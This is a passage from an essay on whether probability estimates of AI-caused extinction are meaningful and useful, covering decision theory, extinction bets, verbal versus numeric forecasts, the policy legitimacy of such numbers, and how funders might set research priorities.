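His own example is an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and you must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Suppose that each egg in the finished omelette is worth one point, that a rotten egg in the bowl ruins everything, and that washing the saucer costs half a point. If $p$ is the probability that the egg is rotten, the expected values are

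$$\text{bowl: } 6(1-p),\qquad \text{saucer: } 5.5-p,\qquad \text{throw away: } 5.$$

The bowl is best if $p$ is below 10%, the saucer if $p$ is between 10% and 50%, and throwing the egg away if $p$ is above 50%.

The theorem applies only to people who accept the axioms. Savage admitted that he didn't see how he could refute anyone who said the axioms went against their taste. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people's choices violate the sure-thing principle when the odds are unknown.

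Savage also doubted that anyone could apply the theory to everything. A person would have to list every possible state of the world and choose one plan for the rest of her life. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power. People have to confine themselves to a "small world", a problem simple enough that they can think through the possible outcomes before choosing. He had no complete rule for selecting a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers of Savage treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

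A foundation could make a small world out of AI risk by listing two grants and two outcomes, catastrophe by 2100 or no catastrophe. The theorem would then apply if the foundation accepts the axioms. But the list might leave out something important, such as the chance that safety research also makes AI more capable. The probabilities would then be consistent with one another but based on an incomplete list. This is a serious limit because so much of the dispute is about what could happen.

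### Bets that nobody can collect

If a person's degree of belief is measured by the odds at which they would bet, extinction is an awkward case, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

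The arrangement solves the problem of payment but shows little about what either man believes. If the world ends, Caplan's money is worthless wherever he has put it, so he only has to consider whether another investment would pay more if the world survives. Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan described the arrangement as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

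If the pessimist discounts the future by 3% a year, a dollar in 2030 is worth 68 cents to him in 2017, and owing $200 in 2030 is like owing $136 at once. Taking the $100 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 27% chance that he will never have to repay it. But if a bank would also lend him $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe it only $147 in 2030 and should borrow there instead, whatever he thinks about AI. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan.

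Yudkowsky replied that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he hoped to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet that the world would survive.

A shorter bet can reveal more. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more. With the same 3% discount, and if no cheaper loan is available, the bet makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of the world ending by then at about 44% or higher. Colbourn may also value the publicity, so his own estimate could be lower. The bet also can't distinguish an estimate of 50% from one of 90%, since either would justify accepting the same terms.

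Colbourn also made a much larger bet, for €10,000, on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he put the chance of doom at about 90% if artificial general intelligence arrived, which he expected within five years. His opponent put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

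A common argument for stating probabilities is that people's choices imply them anyway. Caplan uses a version of it when he remarks that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and infers that such believers don't take their own view seriously. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the costs. If so, a minister who declines to estimate a risk still relies on an implicit estimate, which the public can't see.

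This holds for someone who maximises expected value, but a single choice shows only which side of a threshold their probability is on. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. A minister who adopts the rule must think the catastrophe has at least a 1% chance, and one who rejects it must think the chance is at most 1%. A minister would adopt the rule whether she thought the chance was 2% or 50%, so her choice doesn't show which she believes. If she expects the rule to prevent only half of such catastrophes, the threshold rises to 2%. To find the threshold, an observer therefore has to know how well she thinks the rule would work and how she values the damage.

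Caplan's inference has the same weakness. Someone who thinks the world has a 20% chance of ending within four years thinks she has an 80% chance of having to repay a four-year loan. At 7% annual interest above inflation, she would owe $131 for every $100 borrowed, so her expected repayment is $105. Unless she is impatient to spend, she has no reason to borrow, even though she takes the danger very seriously.

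If people follow another rule, their choices may reveal nothing about how likely they think an outcome is. Suppose a cautious cook always picks the action whose worst result is least bad. With the values above, the worst result is 0 for the bowl, 4.5 for the saucer and 5 for throwing the egg away, so he throws the egg away even if he thinks only one in a hundred is rotten. An observer who assumed he was maximising expected value would conclude that he put the chance above 50%. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes another rule, which is to keep inventing and criticising ideas and choose the one that best survives the criticism.

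The argument works better against critics who make claims about likelihood in words. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, made this point in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had argued that restricting AI could increase the risk, and she asked by how much. They also favoured policies that suit a range of estimates, and she asked what range. A critic can answer the second question without giving their own probability, for example by showing that a policy is justified at any risk above one in a million. But they still have to answer it, because few policies suit every estimate from zero to certainty.

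### Numbers and words

People can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different probabilities by it. In March 1951 US intelligence agencies issued a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

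Kent tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and gives the vocabulary that he and a colleague drew up in response. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he never got the agencies to adopt a fixed list.

Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. But their written report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

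Kent did not want odds for everything, however. He reserved the word "possible", without odds, for important events that analysts knew only to be neither certain nor impossible. He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans. A sceptic could put extinction by AI in this category and still take it seriously. But "possible" applies equally to asteroid impacts and AI, so it doesn't help someone who has to decide which risk to prioritise.

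Clearer numbers wouldn't help much if forecasters couldn't make such fine distinctions. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the American forecasting tournament. They sorted the forecasts into a few categories of equal width, as verbal labels do, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With seven categories, every forecast below about 14% became 7%. They then recalculated the Brier scores, and the table shows how much the error rose on the median question.

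| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, like Kent's scale with its two extremes | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, such as "we believe" and "we doubt" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

For most forecasters, seven well-defined categories were nearly as good as exact percentages, and the large losses in accuracy came from cruder labels. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If an event doesn't happen, 2% and 7.1% are both good forecasts, but rounding 2% to 7.1% raises the error score from 0.0004 to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as much.

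The study gives little direct support for precise estimates of extinction. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none had a horizon of several years. The results for the lowest probability category are even more relevant, because most estimates of extinction fall there. Replacing ordinary forecasters' estimates in that category with 7% reduced their error on the median question by 0.5% under the Brier score and 7.5% under the logarithmic score, so some of their very low probabilities were evidently too low. Superforecasters lost accuracy from the same replacement, by 32% on the median question. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results much better than everyone else's.

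Even when a belief may be wrong, a number can convey it more precisely than words. US intelligence guidelines use "remote" for chances of 1% to 5%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI and the specialists' 3% would both have to be called "remote", which would hide an eightfold disagreement. But a number conveys a belief only if the person has one. The college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament gave far lower estimates as odds than as percentages, so it is hard to say what they believed.

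### Keeping track of changes of mind

A forecaster who says that something "could happen" can claim to have been right whatever follows. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that numbers are better, partly because some people are measurably good at choosing them. He imagines Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, giving a president a 17% chance of being impeached. If events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader does better using their number than any other, Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment.

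That is a good reply to anyone who thinks unique events cannot have probabilities, since each impeachment is unique too. But it relies on the team's record with other political questions, and there is no such record for extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a tentative opinion. He claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd do so because they know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed it.

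The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks Alexander's 50% figure, which is the weakest part of his case. He supports it with the example of an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. There, 50% is reasonable because the labels could be swapped. "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" can't be swapped in this way. If you instead list three outcomes, in which AI destroys the world, damages it or leaves it unharmed, the same reasoning gives destruction a one-third chance. Alexander's advice to start from what people do know doesn't depend on the 50% figure.

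Alexander also uses coins to argue that a probability need not show how much evidence supports it. You should give heads 50% whether you know that a coin is fair or suspect that it is biased but don't know which way. This is correct for one toss, but the two beliefs respond differently to evidence. After three heads in a row, you would still give the fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but you would give the other coin 80% if you had started by thinking every degree of bias equally likely. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more research therefore needs to know how much evidence is behind a probability, as well as the probability itself.

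Hickman is mainly interested in how estimates change. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, one magazine wrote that Russia probably wouldn't move, President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility", and a headline on 9 February ruled it out. A reader could follow the change in risk much more easily from the numbers than from the words. This is a single case, though, and Hickman chose it knowing the outcome.

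She hopes to learn who understands AI better by seeing who is repeatedly surprised by its progress. So far, the short-run results of the 2022 tournament have given little support to that hope. A group's estimate can also change when few of its members change their minds, which is probably what happened when the AI Impacts median doubled.

Hickman gives an example of how people who disagree could compare their reasoning before the question is settled. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

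The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk if it happens imply a total risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her original estimate of one in a million. Hickman describes her change as tenfold, which would have been consistent, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold rise. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had used words such as "negligible" and "more concerned" instead of numbers.

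The worried person's numbers are consistent, and they imply how far his estimate should fall if no attack occurs, which he hasn't stated. If an attack he thinks 80% likely would raise his estimate from 10% to 10.2%, its absence must lower the estimate to 9.2%, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. If he also sets a deadline for the attack, others can check whether he makes that change. This will show how consistently he reasons, but a shift of less than one point will do little to settle his disagreement with the sceptic.

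## Why might governments be wrong to act on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such probabilities to restrict what other people do, and Hickman wrote her defence of forecasting in reply. Whether governments should do this became a practical question in the United States after Coxon resigned. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders also promised a bill to pause AI development.

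### From a forecast to a law

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A state that restricts people owes them reasons they could reasonably accept.
2. If one of those reasons is a forecast, the forecaster must be able to convince a sceptic that it is sound.
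3. A forecaster can do this with past cases, with a theory, or with a good record on other forecasts.
4. None of these is available for human extinction by AI.
5. So estimates of that risk cannot justify restrictions.

A government that makes a law owes people an explanation, because they can't ignore a law the way they can ignore someone's odds on a horse race. This is especially true if the law is expensive and burdens some people much more than others, as with a restriction on releasing AI models openly.

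A good theory can justify a precise probability. Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands the development of AI nearly so well. A forecaster's record might also be a reason to trust an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerated how hard it is to test forecasts of rare events. But skill at forecasting other rare events may still not carry over to AI.

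Narayanan and Kapoor's position is narrower than their title suggests. They accept private uses of these estimates, as well as forecasts of AI milestones, which come due soon enough to show who forecasts well. The milestones need careful definitions. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a measure they thought gave policymakers little information. They also support policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

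They republished the essay in October 2026 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a preface saying they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They want policymakers to realise that extinction estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, do not come from a validated model. That overstates the contrast, since the probabilities in intelligence reports are also judgements, though people can later check many of them.

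In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think the recent warnings are sincere rather than a marketing trick, but wrong and bad for AI safety. They agree with the people issuing the warnings that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes in general.

### A justified number or a justified decision?

A government can often justify a measure without defending any particular probability. It needs to show that the probability of the harm is above the measure's break-even probability, the lowest at which the measure is worth its cost.

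Suppose that compulsory safety tests would cost $10 billion in total and prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which would do $10 trillion of damage. The tests are worth their cost if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 2.1%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%, so both groups could support the tests. Now suppose that a moratorium would cost $1 trillion and prevent half of such catastrophes. It is worth its cost only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 20%, which is higher than either group's median estimate.

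A reader of Hanania commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies. That is true of both measures in this example, but if the moratorium cost half as much, its break-even probability would be 10%, so it would be worth adopting at 17% but not at 2%.

The government still owes an explanation to the sceptic who thinks the risk is one in a million, and must persuade her that it is above 1%, which is easier than persuading her that it is 12%. It can use evidence about how current systems behave in tests and whether anyone knows how to control stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against cheap tests.

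One reader of AI as Normal Technology imagined a spaceship of giant aliens landing. Nobody could calculate the chance that they were dangerous, yet people would expect the government to keep them away from the public until it knew more. So governments can evidently be justified in acting without a probability. But superintelligent AI does not exist yet, whereas everyone could see the spaceship. A long pause in AI development could also be very expensive, while isolating the aliens would inconvenience the public little.

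The principle of legitimacy is also questionable as a test for ordinary laws. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with it, applied it to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. If every reasonable sceptic could veto ordinary laws, a state could hardly pass a budget. But Rawls also wanted public arguments to use scientific conclusions only when they are uncontroversial, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

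### Who bears the burden of proof?

Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more than low ones because campaigners use the high ones to justify restrictions. They say a low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used it to argue for restrictions.

But low estimates are already used in politics to defend leaving companies free to build systems that other people fear. Those people did not consent to the risk. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and she compared the companies to bankers before the 2008 crisis. If the state owes developers reasons for restricting them, it seems to owe bystanders reasons for leaving them exposed.

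Restrictions also harm people who did not consent to them, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI would have helped discover, so the lack of consent doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. One reader of the 2024 essay complained that people leave such harms out of the argument.

The law requires some producers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, and drug companies can do this with clinical trials. But no trial could show that a superintelligent system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and no campaigner can show that the chance is 10%. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, so assigning it decides the policy before anyone has looked at the evidence. It seems fairer to demand more evidence the more harm a choice could do and the harder it would be to reverse, whether the choice is to permit something or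 to prohibit it. Requiring companies to report accidents would then need little evidence, while a worldwide ban would need a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions on AI development are not just unnecessary but likely to increase existential risk. This claim needs its own proof, and several readers asked how they could know it if nobody can estimate the risk. One possible answer is that it is often easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to tell how large the risk is. Someone can be sure that seat belts save lives without knowing how many people will die on the roads next year.

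People disagree, though, about whether intervening on AI would reduce the danger or increase it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic interventions aimed at superintelligence could make things much worse. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) describes one way this might happen, in which allowing only a few organisations to run powerful models gives them dangerous power over everyone else. Asked what would change his mind, Naam named a world in which a single AI model could pose "a material extinction risk". So his policy also depends on a probability, which he evidently thinks is low.

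### Low estimates are unreliable too

If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is presumably too weak to support one of 0.01%. The economist Noah Smith's estimate was 0.1% when he first appeared on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. He later returned, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, to explain why it had, according to Shapira, risen tenfold. The rise is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the expected number of deaths by ten, just as a rise from 5% to 50% would.

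Another guest, Prakash Narayanan, gave a still lower estimate. Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the chance was "literally zero". He also gave a 5% chance that silicon bodies will have replaced all human bodies by then. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can move someone who starts at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that the logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens.

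A minister who decides that the experts' numbers are worthless still needs an estimate of her own, and it may not be low. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, her estimate should be about 2.5%.

Dismissing a forecast of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify a low estimate, though Narayanan and Kapoor's opening example makes this easy to miss. They ask whether you would take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. You wouldn't, because you already have good reasons to think a landing is very unlikely, and those reasons remain once you ignore the prediction. It is much less obvious what probability to start from for an AI catastrophe, because companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI. A person may still have good grounds for a low estimate, but she has to state them.

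Their test for policies is one-sided in the same way. They want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", which would probably rule out a total ban. A reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, a requirement that would rule out doing nothing.

### What a forecast already assumes

Even an accurate forecast can mislead a government, because forecasters take account of what governments will do. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under present laws and a 1% chance under strict new ones. A forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that the new laws will pass should say

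$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 10\%=2.8\%.$$

A minister reads this, decides that 2.8% is tolerable and drops the laws. The risk is now 10%. The forecaster correctly estimated what would happen, but the minister read the estimate as what would happen if she did nothing. As another reader of Hanania put it, some of the optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology, so we can't infer from them that no regulation is needed.

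High estimates can mislead in the opposite direction. A forecaster might say 10% because she thinks no law would make any difference, in which case her estimate is not a reason to pass one. The minister needs two estimates, one with the law and one without. In this example the law would reduce the risk by nine percentage points, which the minister couldn't tell from the single figure of 2.8%. The Delphi study of AI risks asked its experts for estimates with and without new precautions.

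A low estimate of risk may already assume that governments will act, so it cannot show that action is unnecessary. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for the Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. Even if they were sure to succeed, making the chance of an impact practically zero, they would still need to deflect it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk from asteroids without human action, and the risk from climate change without any attempt to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, partly because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

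The reader went too far in concluding that this makes probabilities "entirely useless" for AI. A minister can compare a bill with current law without having to imagine a world with no precautions. The commercial incentive also doesn't guarantee enough safety. As another commenter noted, a factory farmer wants his cows to stay alive but may still treat them badly.

Legislators can't tell from the total probability of extinction which law would reduce it. Harford describes a forecast with a similar limitation, which could have been accurate and still useless. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

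### Fear into numbers and back

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to estimates about a thousand times lower, around 0.015% or less. They think researchers turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. If they are right, the numbers only make those fears look more rigorous.

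In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) calls this look "illusory objectivity" and compares AI forecasts with those of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in that decade, and a computer model called World3 later produced charts that supported similar fears. The comparison is a fair reason for caution, but Ehrlich made a definite claim with a date, so events could prove him wrong, whereas another decade of human survival would hardly count against an estimate of 10%.

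Khan's remark is only one case, and Kent's trouble with "a serious possibility" shows that words can mislead in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, although they strongly disagree with it. The statement gave no probability and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But a minister can't judge whether AI belongs beside those two without some idea of how likely each is.

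Numbers also change as people repeat them, as Hubinger's did. Even Véliz, a critic who wants people to ask where a number comes from, had picked up the wrong deadline. *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) advises readers how to react to a prediction of more than 10% "by 2030".

### Attention and power

Harford worries that predictions about AI distract people from nuclear war, terrorism, financial crises, climate change and pandemics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that the debate about AI's dangers neglects people who misuse the technology. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction, because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. A government that considered only extinction would overlook such a war, even though it could kill hundreds of millions of people,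 perhaps billions.

Warnings of extinction attract attention. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post about everyone dying had over 100 million views within days. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI, about a company neglecting safety for "shiny products", had drawn 6.1 million in 2024. The blog Interconnects attributes the attention to the appeal of fear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the summer's break-ins by groups of AI agents, a danger they consider real, got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation. But Coxon's post contained no percentage, so this is evidence about how people respond to the subject of extinction more than about the effect of probabilities.

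It is harder to show that other dangers lost attention. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or computers as the most important issue. Public interest did jump after the resignation. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in a week as in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

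Numbers can even support Harford's plea not to neglect other risks. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. If those estimates are right, causes other than AI account for roughly 40% or more of the danger.

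Véliz's main concern is power. In The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, she argues that a prediction is often a command disguised as a description. If an executive says that AI will do your job next year, and enough firms believe it and reorganise, they make it come true. A forecast of extinction can't work quite like that, because nobody would obey it, but she fears it will cause panic. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may give power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety.

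Harford retells a story from the book *Prophecy* (2026). An astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France correctly predicted that a lady would die within a week. The king decided to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life.

The same 10% estimate of catastrophe can be used to argue for pausing AI development or for speeding it up, depending on whom the speaker trusts. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a plan that Scott Alexander favours, in which the more careful AI companies race ahead so that they have time to make their systems safe before careless rivals catch up. Buterin argues that in practice this is no different from an openly domineering plan to win the race.

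None of this shows whether the 10% is right. Zvi disputes the theory that talk of extinction is marketing. He argues that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing it and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they speak. Still, if a forecaster can't show how she reached a number, other people have to take it on trust, so it is reasonable to ask who she is and what she stands to gain, as Véliz recommends.

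Her other argument is weaker. She compares nine forecasters' estimate of 30.5% with the superforecasters' 0.38% and concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The first figure was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and the second was for extinction by 2100, so the two groups were answering different questions. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless.

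### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose a quadrillion people ($10^{15}$) could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save a million expected lives. This reasoning could justify spending a large budget on almost any extinction scenario, however flimsy.

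People who worry about AI know this problem well. Bostrom discussed it in his paper *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers his victim an enormous reward for handing over the wallet. The mugger can keep raising the offer until it outweighs any doubt about whether he will pay.

Most estimates in the AI debate are far too high for this objection to apply. If the risk is 3%, as the median AI specialist in the tournament thought, the expected loss is 240 million of the eight billion people alive today, without counting anyone in the future. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 30 million. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would still have to consider both. The conclusion also depends on the size of the estimate, unlike Pascal's. At a risk of 0.003%, the expected loss would fall to 240,000. People routinely pay to avoid risks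 smaller than the tournament's, and the same reader remarked that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Whether it does depends on how much the measure would reduce the risk and what people would give up for it. But they are right that the 1% estimate matters a great deal, so the dispute is again about whether anyone has good evidence for it.

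The follow-up essay accepts the same kind of calculation for pandemics. It cites a 2019 international report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 per person, preparation would cost about $16 billion a year worldwide. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and preparation would prevent a tenth of 50 million deaths, this would save an average of 50,000 lives a year at $320,000 each. The 1% is an assumption here, but there have been enough pandemics to check whether it is reasonable, while no such record exists for AI.

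Pascal's problem can come back when someone considers a small action against a large risk. A donation that lowered a 3% risk by one part in a billion would save about a quarter of one expected life among people alive today. The donor could call a large donation like this a bargain only if she counted enormous numbers of future people, and her case would again depend on a tiny probability of an enormous gain. But a law that cut the same risk by a tenth would save 24 million expected lives among people alive today.

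## How do the numbers set priorities for research and funding?

No foundation can buy a tenth off a 3% risk with a single grant. A foundation has a limited budget and several dangers to choose from, so it needs to know how much of each danger its next grant would remove. The usual calculation is

$$\text{expected lives saved per dollar}=\frac{p\,N\,s}{c},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $N$ is the number of people it would kill, $s$ is the share of the risk that some extra work would remove, and $c$ is the cost of that work. Effective altruists usually discuss this under three headings: scale, tractability (how readily work reduces the danger) and neglectedness (how little other people already spend on it). Neglectedness matters because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth.

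The table compares two invented dangers, either of which would kill all eight billion people alive today.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 3% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 240 million | 8 million |
| Share of the risk that $100 million removes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected lives saved | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost per life saved | about $4,200 | $1,250 |

Although A is thirty times as likely as B, spending the money on B saves more than three times as many lives. A would be the better choice only if $100 million removed more than 1 part in 3,000 of A's risk. The better choice can also change as funding grows. Once researchers have done the easy work on B, another $100 million might remove only 0.2% of B's risk and save about 16,000 lives. In that case, the next grant should go to A.

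Estimates of $s$ are often less reliable than estimates of $p$. Astronomers can count the asteroids that a new telescope finds, but nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the chance of extinction. Two people who agree that the risk is 3% could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of how much a grant would reduce it.

The table also counts only people alive today. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if a funder counts future generations as well, a higher risk doesn't always make prevention more valuable. Suppose every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect to last five centuries, including this one, if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of getting those five centuries, which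 is worth 0.1 of a century. At a risk of 1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of getting a hundred centuries, which is also worth 0.1 of a century.

If life improves over time, pessimists should value the same proportional cut in risk less than optimists do. On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Thorstad considers a world in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In that world, someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher should value the cut a hundred times less. All this assumes that the risk continues in later centuries. If this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be safe, cutting a high risk is worth more than cutting a low one. A funder who counts future people therefore also needs a forecast of the risk in later centuries, which is even harder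 to check than a forecast for this one.

### Is a ranking sturdier than the figures?

A funder who distrusts the exact figures might hope to use only their ranking. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) argue that how accurate a probability needs to be depends on its use. An insurer needs an accurate probability, but someone setting priorities may only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another. Groups that want to work together need even less, and may only have to agree on an upper or lower limit.

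Two years later, Beard and colleagues wrote that setting priorities does require quantified risks. The example above supports the later view because B is a hundred times as tractable as A. The funder therefore has to know whether A is more than a hundred times as likely as B, which a ranking doesn't show. A ranking is enough only when the more likely danger is also at least as tractable.

Rowe and Beard also warn that people can easily misapply a figure produced for another purpose. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, because he needed to decide how much weight to give future generations. That comes to almost 10% a century, but it was an assumption for an economic model, and ranking it beside estimates of particular dangers would be a mistake.

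Rankings can differ too. The best-known list of estimates is in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote the paper on flawed safety arguments discussed earlier. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared some of Ord's figures with the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament.

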